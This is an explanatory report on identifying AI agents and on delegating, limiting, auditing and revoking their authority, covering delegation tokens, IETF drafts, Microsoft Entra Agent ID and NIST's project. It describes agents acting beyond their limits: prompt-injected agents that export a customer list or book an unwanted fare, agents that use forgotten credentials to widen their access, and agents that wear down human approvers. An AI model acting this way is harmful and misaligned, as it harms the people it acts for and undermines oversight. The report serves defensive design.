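An ID that an agent shows everywhere can work like a tracking cookie and may reveal more. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines asking an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information, but companies that could link her agent's requests might piece it together.

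Using a separate pseudonym for each service answers most of this objection but reduces safety somewhat. In another of the 2024 scenarios, several services report a malfunctioning agent, and its deployer shuts it down after noticing that all the complaints concern one ID. With separate pseudonyms, only the deployer could tell that the complaints concerned the same agent. That seems acceptable, because the deployer usually has the agent's activity in its logs. Pseudonyms matter more for a personal assistant that keeps the same ID for years than for an instance that lasts ten minutes.

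Leaks are harder to deal with. If a deployer keeps a database that matches IDs to user accounts, anyone who steals it can identify wealthy or important people. The 2025 paper adds that attackers who know which websites an agent visits could plant malicious instructions there. An intermediary that holds names for many deployers would be an even more attractive target, and Moltbook's exposure of its users' email addresses showed how easily a register of owners can leak. Personhood credentials hide names from the services, but the issuer must still store enough information to avoid enrolling the same person twice.

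Hiding names does less to prevent discrimination, because services can still discriminate by other attributes if those reveal enough. Chan and colleagues worry that services will rank users by whatever information in an ID correlates with fraud and refuse people who have done nothing wrong. They compare this with automated filters for toxic language, which can be biased against African American English.

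Personhood credentials also disadvantage people who cannot or will not enrol. Browserbase's version of AgentKit requires an Orb scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World's wider product includes sign-in options without biometrics. Having several issuers would also help these people. Losing access to a better browser is a mild penalty, but if most services imposed similar penalties, the agents of people without credentials might work badly everywhere, and those people would have little real choice about enrolling.

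The most serious objection to an intermediary is that governments could use it to identify dissidents. Its purpose is to release names on legal demand, and an order to identify a dissident goes through the same process as one to identify a scammer. The technology can't be used to separate justified orders from abusive ones, so protection has to come from the courts and the choice of the intermediary's country.

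Adler and colleagues aim to leave the issuer with nothing useful to hand over. But they warn that a government issuing credentials might force services to surrender their records, and that a fully private system would have to withstand this. They also note that Chinese ministries had recently proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities.

This kind of protection limits victims' ability to hold someone responsible. If the matplotlib agent had carried a proof of personhood and GitHub had required one, GitHub could have banned the agent's owner from opening new accounts, but Shambaugh would still have had nobody to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents, and the 2024 paper proposes limiting ID requirements to settings such as large payments and contact with strangers. The patient's renewal is a good case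 for combining the options, with the doctor's name made public and the patient's kept confidential.

### Borrowed IDs, self-run agents and false accusations

People can lend an ID or use it to obtain something for someone else, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. Lenders risk having the borrower's misconduct on their own record. This may deter people who expect to need the ID again, but it will not deter those poor or indifferent enough to rent it out.

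Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services let people use a personhood credential without limits. Workers would prove that they are human and hand the resulting accounts to bots, as some already solve picture puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. Delegation to agents makes these farms harder to spot, because passing proof of personhood to software is now the intended use. With a limit per person, a scammer who wants a thousand people's worth of access would at least have to recruit a thousand people.

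An agent on a private computer has no deployer to issue its ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites. Without such a service, people who run their own agents might have to rent an agent from a company or lose access to services. But Let's Encrypt only has to make a simple check that the applicant controls the website. Most of the attributes of an agent run at home could come only from the person running it, so an automatic certificate would prove little beyond possession of a key.

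AgentKit avoids this difficulty by checking the human. Unchained lists OpenClaw among the agents that can connect to AgentKit, so the owner of the matplotlib agent could have used it on their own machine. But the set-up for ordinary users relies on an API key, and anyone who steals the key may also be able to use the owner's verification as a human.

An attacker with a stolen ID could send spam or break into computers using an agent that appears to belong to somebody else, and the person falsely accused may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. Prompt injection creates a similar problem without theft, since the hijacked agent has its own genuine ID, which leads investigators to a user who is also a victim. Chan and colleagues say that IDs should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation, and that everyone who can see an ID should be able to see whether it has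 been compromised. Both rules are sensible, but the second requires the owner or deployer to notice the compromise first.

### What companies have built since 2025

Most of the new products identify a key or a person, and few follow the 2024 design closely. Base's *Agent registration* describes a public registry on the Base blockchain where other software can look up an agent. A service can use the registration to check that a request comes from the registered agent, and a second registry collects signals about the agent's reputation. The registries provide an identifier with some attributes, but a key that stays valid shows continuity of control and may be weak evidence of which instance is using it.

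World has kept extending its system. In September, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) described software for building zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps, for uses such as age checks. In October, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) described tools for banks that include agent verification. Other companies focus on the moment when a person approves an action. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) covers Token's fingerprint authentication for agents and Proof's signed authorisation.

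Standards bodies are still working on the question that Chan and colleagues started with. Flanagan, who co-authored *Personhood credentials*, attended the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. In a joint session there, the groups responsible for OAuth and for the identities of running software discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a program or to one instance of it. She observes that the standards have not always been precise about this, and asks what a service needs to know when an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent. Until companies agree on an answer, a trail of parent and child IDs is likely to break when it passes from one company to another.

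## Signed delegation from users to agents

An agent's ID and a check on its user's identity don't show what the user has allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a permission that the user signs. A service could then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permission the agent is using. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, so websites could reuse much of their existing login software. The paper does not test the design.

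### Three linked tokens

Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight. She logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. She then registers the agent there and signs a delegation token for it. If she created the agent through an AI company, the registration could happen in the background. The agent now has three tokens to show an airline.

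| Token | Contents | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the traveller, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID provider signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier and, optionally, the agent's abilities, limits and links to other systems | The agent's owner holds the keys; the provider can confirm the registration |
| Delegation token | Scope, expiry, where to check for withdrawal, and references to the other two tokens | The traveller signs it |

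The references can be hashes of the two ID tokens. If an attacker copied the delegation token and presented it with a different agent's ID, the hash would not match. An attacker who copied all three tokens could still use them, unless the airline made the agent prove that it held its private key.

The airline would check the request in roughly this order:

1. The provider's signature on the traveller's ID token is valid.
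2. The agent's token is genuine, and the agent holds the matching key.
3. The traveller signed the delegation token, and its references match the other two tokens.
4. The permission has not expired, and she has not withdrawn it.
5. The booking falls within the scope.

The agent's own token is useful even when it is clear whom the agent works for. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine site with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the patient's record includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent recommends a diagnosis, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the site had received a token listing the agent's limits, it could have prompted a human to watch the video.

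The user's signature is the hardest part to implement, because few people have a signing key or would know how to use one. The traveller's phone could hold the key and sign when she unlocks it. If the AI company held the key instead, the signature would prove only that the company believed, or was willing to claim, that she had agreed.

South and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks of relying on an OpenID provider. The traveller may have to log in separately for each service, and the provider can see which services her agent visits. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that a service can check without contacting a central provider, would give her more privacy. But developers would have to rebuild features that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and withdrawing tokens.

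### Impersonation and delegation in the log

Many agents use their user's access. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an employee's agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page and exports a customer list. Because the agent used the employee's token, the company's security log shows a legitimate export by the employee, and nothing in the log would support her if she denied making it.

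OAuth has had a partial remedy since 2020, when *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defined token exchange. In token exchange, a program gives a server one token and receives another for the next step. The new token can have a subject field, "sub", naming the person whose authority the program is using, and an actor field, "act", naming the program. With both fields filled in, the log would show that an agent had exported the list on the employee's behalf, but not that the agent was following instructions from a web page.

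The same standard permits impersonation. In an example from Token Protocol Explorer, a site that demonstrates login protocols, Charlie asks a server for a token to act as Bob. The server checks a "may_act" field to see whether Charlie has permission, then issues a token with no actor field. Other services cannot tell this token apart from one that Bob obtained himself. A company that adopts token exchange can therefore still have logs that name only the user.

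Company practice is further behind than the standard is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### Turning plain instructions into scopes

The traveller might tell her agent, "Book me something sensible to Lisbon for under $600, and not too early." A language model can probably follow this, but the airline's computer needs a rule that always gives the same answer. South and colleagues advise against using the instructions given to an agent as the only safeguard, because models misread them and hostile text can override them.

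They distinguish between limiting tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limiting resources, such as particular files or databases. Resource limits are easier to enforce because a system can list its files and refuse access to any that are not on the list. Their method has three steps:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and change directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders.
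2. A language model turns this into formal rules, which allow the project's directories and deny a folder called "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them and approves them.

Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an agent that has been tricked still cannot open the denied folder. But the language model can make mistakes in the second step. If the project directory contained a folder called "invoices", the model might not classify it as financial, and the user might approve the rules without noticing. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers will miss errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker might target the translation itself. Rules also go out of date when someone adds a new folder.

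For the flight, a model could turn "Lisbon", "under $600" and "not too early" into a destination, a price limit and an earliest departure time, say 08:00. "Sensible" has no obvious equivalent. The agent could ask the traveller about doubtful cases, although frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. The airline also has to enforce the limits. If it ignores the price field, only the agent enforces the $600 limit.

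### A $600 limit passed from one agent to another

At 09:00, the traveller gives agent A permission until 12:00 to search for flights and book one for up to $600. Agent A lets agent B, a specialist in finding fares, search but not book until 10:00.

An action is allowed only if every grant in the chain allows it. The effective scope of a chain of n grants is S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, where Sᵢ is the set of actions that grant i permits. The effective expiry is the earliest of the expiry times.

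| Grant | Actions | Price limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to A | Search, book | $600 | 12:00 |
| A to B | Search | No purchases | 10:00 |
| B's effective permission | Search | No purchases | 10:00 |

Now suppose A mistakenly lets B search and book for up to $900 until 15:00. B could still only search and book for up to $600 until 12:00, because the rule stops B from getting more authority than A had. But A could pass on more than the traveller wanted, so she would need a separate rule about what A may delegate. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment design from the company ChainIT that includes such a rule in each grant to an agent.

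Spending limits raise another problem, because an intersection of permissions doesn't track the total spent. If A gives B and a third agent permission to book for up to $600 each, both chains are valid and the traveller could pay $1,200. Even A could book two $550 flights unless the permission covers only one booking. Some system has to keep a running total and update it before each purchase. Blackburn and colleagues note that two simultaneous requests can exceed a limit if both read the same balance, so their design reserves the money before authorising the payment.

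*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names two main unsolved problems: limiting combined actions and enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

### What the last service can verify

When B contacts a flight-search service, its token might contain these fields, with the time simplified:

```
sub:    traveller-7
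act:    agent-B
          act: agent-A
scope:  flights:search
exp:    10:00
```

B is the current actor, and the nested field records that A came before it. The service can check the issuer's signature, the expiry and the scope. If the issuer tied the token to B's private key, the service can also check that the sender holds that key.

The service has much less evidence about A. According to a draft on actor chains submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), earlier actors in RFC 8693 are only informational. The standard does not define how to preserve and check the path across successive exchanges. The service therefore has to trust the issuer's claims that A was involved and that B's scope is narrower than A's. It also cannot see what the traveller originally asked for.

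One solution is for each party to sign its own grant and pass the whole chain along, so that the service could compare the grants itself. Another is the macaroon, a type of token whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer computes a code from the original permission with a secret key. Each holder who adds a restriction uses the current code to compute a new one and passes on only the new one. B would need A's earlier code to remove the "search only" restriction, and A never sent it. In the basic version, checking the final code requires the issuer's secret key, which is a drawback when the parties are strangers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a recent system that uses macaroons to stop agents from expanding their permissions, although choosing the right initial scope may still depend on a language model.

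A complete chain also reveals more to the service than it needs. Flanagan observes that a service can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The flight-search company does not need the traveller's name, and might not need A's either. The draft on actor chains offers six versions of its tokens, which differ in whether the service sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and in how strongly it can verify what it sees.

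### Why chains break between organisations

Inside one company, the same server can issue all the tokens and enforce the rule that each scope must be narrower than the last. In the flight example, A might belong to an AI company and B to a travel firm, and the two may never have dealt with each other. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an IETF draft proposal, explains that the receiving organisation has to judge permissions issued under another organisation's keys, usually without an agreement that covers the request. According to the draft, often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, and an outsider cannot confirm that the issuer followed it.

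The travel firm must first decide whether to trust the AI company's signing server, then work out what the scope means, because "flights:search" might include the traveller's saved passport details at one company but not at another. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own formal reading of the permission. In their example, an accounting agent answers a project agent's request by offering read-only access to two columns of a transactions database, and the user or the project agent approves this before work starts. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but the accounting agent's company still has to enforce the limit.

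Systems also record actors differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. One kind is the transaction token, which is short-lived and carries the details of a single request through a company's internal services. If the travel firm converts B's access token into a transaction token and drops the nested actor field, A will no longer appear in its records. Some links may not use OAuth. Sweeney, an engineer, asked on an IETF mailing list in 2026 for guidance on chains in which one agent logs in with a cookie or an API key. Cookies and API keys don't normally include a signed record of who delegated what.

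### The state of the internet standards

The IETF has many proposals for agent delegation but no agreed way to combine them. Anyone can submit a draft, and most of those discussed here are individual submissions that no IETF group has adopted. The draft *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that OAuth extensions cover separate parts of the problem and no specification defines how they fit together. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026) proposes nested actor fields for agents that delegate to one another.

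The OAuth working group held online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026) writes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group was examining whether some of the protocol's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. She warns that a proposal under discussion has not necessarily been accepted.

A second group, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. In July, its members were making final comments on a draft about workload credentials, which link a running program to a key. The draft's editors hoped to finish before the San Francisco meeting, IETF 127, according to the IETF minutes. WIMSE has also adopted AIMS, a broader design for agent identity. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections, so its adoption is progress, though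 the group can still change the text.

Choosing a delegation protocol is more confusing for developers because two independent proposals are both called AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). One extends OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Some companies are starting with easier cases. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), written with engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, describes how an agent can get access to another company's service without an administrator setting up each agent. It covers agents acting for themselves but not agents acting for a user.

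Shared rules for recording what agents did are at an earlier stage. Mirja Kühlewind proposed an IETF session called AUDIT in May. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the session request, has been marked "Declined" since 6 July, but the session took place at IETF 127. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions and set aside the longest slot, 30 minutes, for discussing the scope and charter of a possible working group. Speakers also covered the difference between logging and auditing, and presented cases such as agents that set up cloud services for a company. A common audit format that a pharmacy or an airline could rely on is therefore probably some way off.

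### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

The traveller's grant to A lasts until 12:00, but A would normally receive shorter access tokens under it. Suppose the first token lasts from 09:00 to 10:00, and she changes her mind at 09:10. Some services check tokens offline, verifying the signature and expiry without asking the issuer. The signature is still valid and the token has not expired, so these services will accept it for another 50 minutes.

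Tokens with shorter lifetimes reduce the delay. If users withdraw permission at random moments, an offline service will go on accepting the token for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and two and a half minutes for a 5-minute token. They also require more requests to the issuer, since an agent working for eight hours would need 96 five-minute tokens instead of 8 hourly ones. When a user withdraws permission, the issuer must also cancel A's refresh token.

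A service can also check the token's status with the issuer each time an agent uses it, so that a withdrawal takes effect at the next request. However, if the issuer's server fails, the service has to either refuse every agent or accept tokens that it can't check. The checks also show the issuer which services the agent uses. To save time, a service may store the answer for a few minutes, but a withdrawal can then be delayed by that long.

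| Method | Longest delay after withdrawal at minute 10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked offline | 50 minutes | Slow to stop |
| 5-minute tokens, checked offline | 5 minutes | Twelve times as many tokens |
| Online check, answer stored for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Services must ask the issuer regularly |
| Online check at every request | Until the next request | Depends on the issuer being available; less privacy |
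| Revocation by delegation link | Depends on how services learn of it | Someone must keep a record of every link |

Blackburn and colleagues accept a stored status for lower-risk transactions and require a live one for riskier transactions. In the flight example, the search service could check offline because an outdated permission to search does little harm, but the airline should check online before it takes $600.

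When the traveller withdraws A's permission, B still has its own token. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats every delegation as a link in a network. When the traveller removes her link to A, B loses the authority it received through A. If B also works for her calendar agent, it keeps the permission it received through that agent, because those links are still in place. This is more precise than shutting down B altogether, but it doesn't notify services any sooner, and those that check B's token offline will accept it until 10:00.

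Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also keep delegations in a network that a system consults when an agent acts. A grant can have conditions that a fixed token handles badly, such as being valid only inside the company's computer network. They prove that the method preserves the company's existing access rules, and they measure the extra computing time on large artificial sets of permissions. The method should suit a company that controls its own permission system better than a chain of strangers, who would have to agree on whose delegation network to consult.

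Even an immediate withdrawal of permission can miss an action that is already queued. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its permissions and then queued. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. A program that relies on the earlier approval would still send the order. Shajari's system compares the versions just before sending and rejects the order. In controlled tests, it blocked outdated actions before they reached a simulated broker, but the tests covered only trading. The method also needs a checkpoint immediately before the action takes effect, which an airline would have to provide for outside agents.

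### When a valid permission produces the wrong result

Suppose A opens a travel site with hidden text telling agents to choose a particular non-refundable fare. A books it for $590. The traveller's signature is genuine, the permission is current, and the price is below $600. The log correctly lists her and A. She still has a ticket she did not want, and no check on the delegation chain would have caught the problem. Even without an attacker, if she asks for a flight to Portland, A might book one to Maine when she meant Oregon.

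The main objection to signed delegation as a safeguard is that it establishes that an agent had permission for a kind of action, while the user cares about a particular result. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent as one of five gaps that "more engineering effort alone will not close". That seems too pessimistic for simple purchases, where a person can specify the route, date, price and refund terms. It is more convincing for open-ended work, where people often don't know what they want until they see the result.

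Surapani and colleagues treat hidden instructions as a way to get around authorisation. The web page isn't authorised to spend the traveller's money, but its hidden instructions trick an agent that is. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. The review recommends tracking where information came from as well as who delegated authority, and checking both before each action. ToolFence, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks the source of sensitive values in an agent's requests. If the traveller required the destination to come from her own message, a web page couldn't change it. But A has to get prices and fare conditions from web pages, so the same rule can't protect those.

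A second approach is to have the user approve the exact action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a separate program holds the user's credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved, so the agent never receives the credentials. Blackburn and colleagues compute a hash from the payer, recipient, amount and other details of a payment, then issue a credential that works once and only for that hash. Payment mandates use a related idea. If hostile text changes the flight after the traveller has approved it, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. The payment still goes through if hostile text led the agent to recommend a bad fare and the traveller approved it.

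South and colleagues place more emphasis on limiting the damage. An agent that cannot open the company's financial folders will not leak them, whatever instructions it reads on a web page. Similarly, the traveller can lose at most $600 if the airline enforces the limit and A can book only once. Limiting the damage is the most dependable defence because nobody has to judge what the user meant. It works best with narrow permissions, but these are also the most likely to stop an agent halfway through a legitimate task.

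The 2026 measurements provide little evidence of how well these methods protect users' intentions. Shajari tested whether a system rejected outdated actions, and Ibrahim and Li measured computing time, but neither result shows how often permitted actions turn out to be unwanted. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also count the unauthorised actions that an agent could have taken. An agent with access to all customer records might complete its task without misusing them and get a perfect score, even though the next web page it reads could cause it to misuse them.

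The traveller may have to pay for the bad ticket. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for an agent's acts if an outsider reasonably believed that the agent had permission, even when it did not. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply such rules to AI agents. They expect signed delegation to help because an airline could check an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. Here the check would favour the airline, which could produce the traveller's signature on a permission to spend up to $600. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, can help a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system that offers no reasonable way to correct it. The traveller would have more trouble using it because her own agent made the mistake.

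## Company directories of agents

Most organisations keep a staff directory that is used to control who may log in and which files and programs each person may use. Some software companies now let customers add AI agents to the same directory. Signed delegation is easiest inside a single organisation, but somebody there still has to know which agents exist and look after each one. Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's directory service, is meant to help with this.

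### What Microsoft records about an agent

Microsoft defines an agent identity as an Entra account that identifies an AI agent and lets it authenticate. Each identity comes from a blueprint, a parent definition that can pass permissions to all its agents. An agent that needs services built for people, such as email, can also have a user account like an employee's.

In a post about the preview version, Microsoft compares an agent's ID to the identification number that a factory stamps on each car, but agents do not always have their own ID. In Microsoft Foundry, a tool for building agents, all the agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them. Login records from testing can therefore show which project acted but not which of its agents. Chan and colleagues proposed a much more precise system, with a separate ID for every instance.

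In Microsoft Entra, a person can be an agent's owner, sponsor or manager. The owner is a technical administrator, often the developer, and has little to do with the organisation that controls the agent's existence, so "technical owner" is a clearer name. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. This role is the closest to a representative, but a sponsor needs no licence and might not be an employee, since people with guest accounts qualify. The manager is the person the agent reports to on the organisation chart. According to Microsoft, only an agent's user account can have a manager.

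| | Technical owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | People or other software | People or certain groups | One person |
| Must an agent have one? | No | Yes, at creation | No |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Request more access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its user account |
| Change the sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent, or delete it reversibly | Yes | Yes | No |
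| Re-enable or restore it | Yes | No | No |
| Delete it permanently | Yes | No | No |

Other Microsoft pages have said that sponsors can enable agents. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry on an independent site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, records a change on 4 September that removed this power. The newer rule is a good one because a sponsor can stop a suspicious agent at once but cannot quietly restart one that a colleague has stopped. However, an agent need not have a technical owner, and without one, only an administrator can undo a mistaken shutdown.

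### One agent from creation to retirement

Suppose the clinic wants an agent to remind patients about unpaid bills. Ms Ortiz, who runs the billing office, creates it on 1 March 2027 with one of Microsoft's agent-building tools, and Mr Lund, an IT technician, becomes its technical owner. Ms Ortiz doesn't name a sponsor, so Entra makes her the sponsor. Entra doesn't do this to agent administrators, because they would become responsible for every agent they set up. A program that creates agents with no person involved has to name a sponsor.

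Making an agent's creator responsible for it is convenient, but the creator may be a developer who will never use the agent. Simform, a software consultancy, considers naming a human an improvement on the earlier shared service accounts, but asks which person is named.

The agent starts with whatever permissions its blueprint passes on. Ortiz then requests an access package, a bundle that can include group memberships, permissions in other applications and administrative roles. An approver at the clinic grants it until 1 September. The agent could also have requested the package itself, and then the approver might have been the first person to consider whether the agent needed it.

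In June, Lund takes another job. An administrator adds his successor as technical owner and removes him. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes these as separate tasks. If the administrator forgets to remove Lund, his name stays on the record. Removing him doesn't change any password or key he copied, so his successor should replace those. The clinic can write a policy for agents whose owners have left, but Microsoft notes that the policy also has to be enforced.

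As 1 September approaches, Entra notifies Ortiz that the agent's access will soon expire. She can ask for an extension, which may require a new approval. If she declines or ignores the message, the agent loses its access on that date. This is a sensible default because neglect leads to less access.

Reviews before the expiry date depend more on people carrying them out. In May 2026, a Microsoft (2026) employee told customers that they could require sponsors or owners to verify their agents periodically, but that these reviews were still manual. Microsoft has since previewed policies that prompt for regular reconfirmation and can act against agents that are not reconfirmed. *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, another page on the tracking site, describes a preview in which reviewers approve or deny whole access packages. A denial takes effect when the review ends, so access denied on the first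 day of a two-week review continues for almost two weeks.

Ortiz resigns in October, and Entra transfers her sponsorship to her manager, but nobody tells the manager unless the clinic has set up notifications. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the agent then keeps running with its existing permissions while "no human actively knows" about the new responsibility. The sponsor field would look correct in an audit because it would name a current employee. Microsoft explains how the clinic can prevent this with a workflow that emails the manager and any other sponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves. Agent ID is available to all Entra customers, but some governance features need additional licences, so a small clinic might have the sponsor field without the tools to keep it current.

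At the end of the year the clinic changes its billing system, and nobody remembers to delete the reminder agent. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the tracking site's page for the product, describes a preview policy for inactive agents. The policy notifies an agent's technical owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. If the reminder agent last ran on 31 December 2027, these steps would fall on 29 February 2028, 30 March 2028 and 30 March 2029. An administrator has to switch the policy on and should name someone else to receive the notices, because the agent may have no technical owner. An agent that still logs in every night to check an empty folder would presumably count as active, so the policy wouldn't disable or delete it.

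Simform reports that an abandoned draft agent in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool, also keeps its identity until somebody deletes the agent, and that nobody is responsible for doing so by default. The company may not notice the problem until the directory reaches its size limit and an employee cannot create a new agent.

Microsoft's guides to these features are good evidence of what a careful company can do with Entra, but hardly any evidence of how companies use it in practice. They give no figures on how often sponsors respond to notices or how many sponsor entries are wrong.

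### NIST's project for companies

NIST wants to show companies how to build this kind of system from products they can already buy. In a concept paper open for comment from February to April 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed building examples in a laboratory and publishing a practical guide. They suggested examples in office work, computer security and software development.

Several of its questions can't be settled by a sponsor field. Booth and colleagues asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when the human approves an action, and how to prove later that the human approved it. They also asked how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. One standard on their list, SCIM, automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. When the clinic retired its reminder agent, SCIM could in principle remove the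 agent's account from both the billing program and the directory.

The NIST centre running the project has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of AI.) Two industry coalitions told NIST that companies should be able to audit the link between agent and person, the limits of the delegation and the context of each transaction. Kotz reports that they also want records to separate what the human intended from what the agent did. Entra's sponsor field falls well short of that, because Ortiz may be responsible for the reminder agent without having intended any particular reminder.

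NIST followed the concept paper with two blog posts. The first, in August, covered common bad practices and recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three colleagues, October 2026) discussed the design of the systems that manage these identities. The project is still collecting comments and has not yet published the practical guide.

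### How company records go wrong

A directory entry is useful only if the agent signs in with its own identity rather than a password an employee has shared. According to NIST, shared credentials matter most for payments and health information, where someone may well deny making a request. Agents' keys and tokens also end up in configuration files, notes and logs that many employees can read. Anyone who finds the reminder agent's key could send bills as the agent, and the directory would point to Ortiz. The figures on shared API keys cited by Otsuka and colleagues suggest that this problem is common.

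Running an agent on an employee's own computer and account causes a similar problem, even if nobody hands over a password. A developer's coding agent can open whatever the developer can, and its actions look like hers. NIST points out that such agents are also hard to list centrally. It recommends running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access to only a few files and tools. This limits the damage an agent can do, but the company still has to find out that the agent exists.

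Entra's Conditional Access rules have a related gap. They let a company allow or block logins, including those of agents, but a rule aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a logged-in user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of the request. If the clinic blocked the reminder agent with such a rule, the agent might still be able to act using Ortiz's access. The clinic would need a second rule covering users, or would have to disable the agent.

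Banning agents may lead to more unregistered ones. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* warns that if a company disables all agent identities, its teams may turn to ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent. Microsoft is trying to make registration automatic for its own products, and in September 2026 it began moving Copilot Studio agents without an Agent ID into the system. Automatic registration does not cover an agent that an employee downloads and runs under her own name.

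Even registered agents can be hard to find in the records. When someone creates an agent identity, Entra's audit log lists the event as "Create service principal", the same label it uses for ordinary software. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* tells investigators to check a separate field that shows whether an agent was involved.

Permissions tend to accumulate because people notice when an agent has too little access, but rarely when it has too much. A blueprint can make this worse because its agents inherit permissions from it. They can be set to inherit only the permissions an administrator has listed, or everything the blueprint may pass on for an application, including permissions added later. An administrator who wants one agent to read patients' addresses could give the same access to thirty others. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list, and it blocks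 some of the most powerful permissions from passing to agents at all.

NIST is concerned that an agent with excess permissions and a vague goal may try tools that nobody expected it to use, or find forgotten credentials and use them to get further access. Expiry dates are a better defence than reviews because they work even when nobody has time to check. But in Entra they apply to access packages, and an agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint.

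Switching off an agent can fail as well. Microsoft sometimes disables an agent identity after detecting abuse, but Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft systems, warns that the identity can still obtain tokens unless the customer has also disabled the account. Tokens the agent already holds may also keep working for a while, as with any withdrawn permission.

### Approvals that nobody reads

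Asking a human to approve each new step may make it easy to keep someone responsible, but an agent that keeps asking for access can wear that person down. NIST compares the likely result to a known attack on logins, in which an intruder sends a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. With an agent, this can happen without an attacker. The record then shows an approval by a named person who may not have read the request.

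This could leave the employee worse off than if there were no approval step. If the reminder agent sends a threatening letter to the wrong patient, the clinic can produce a log showing that Ortiz clicked "allow", though she may have clicked it forty times that morning. The same can happen with requests to extend access. An approver who receives them in batches has a strong incentive to approve them all, since refusing one may break something and approving one usually has no visible consequences.

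NIST mentions approving a "flight plan", a set of actions the agent intends to take, instead of approving each action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also favours fewer, more important decisions. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, asks organisations to make humans meaningfully accountable for agents by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. For the reminder agent, a reasonable checkpoint would be sending a patient's debt to a collection agency. Ortiz might get two of those requests a week and could read both.

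Letting agents ask people for help also creates a risk that an agent could use a request for information to obtain a password and then impersonate the person who typed it in. NIST notes that the Model Context Protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

### A named person or a team

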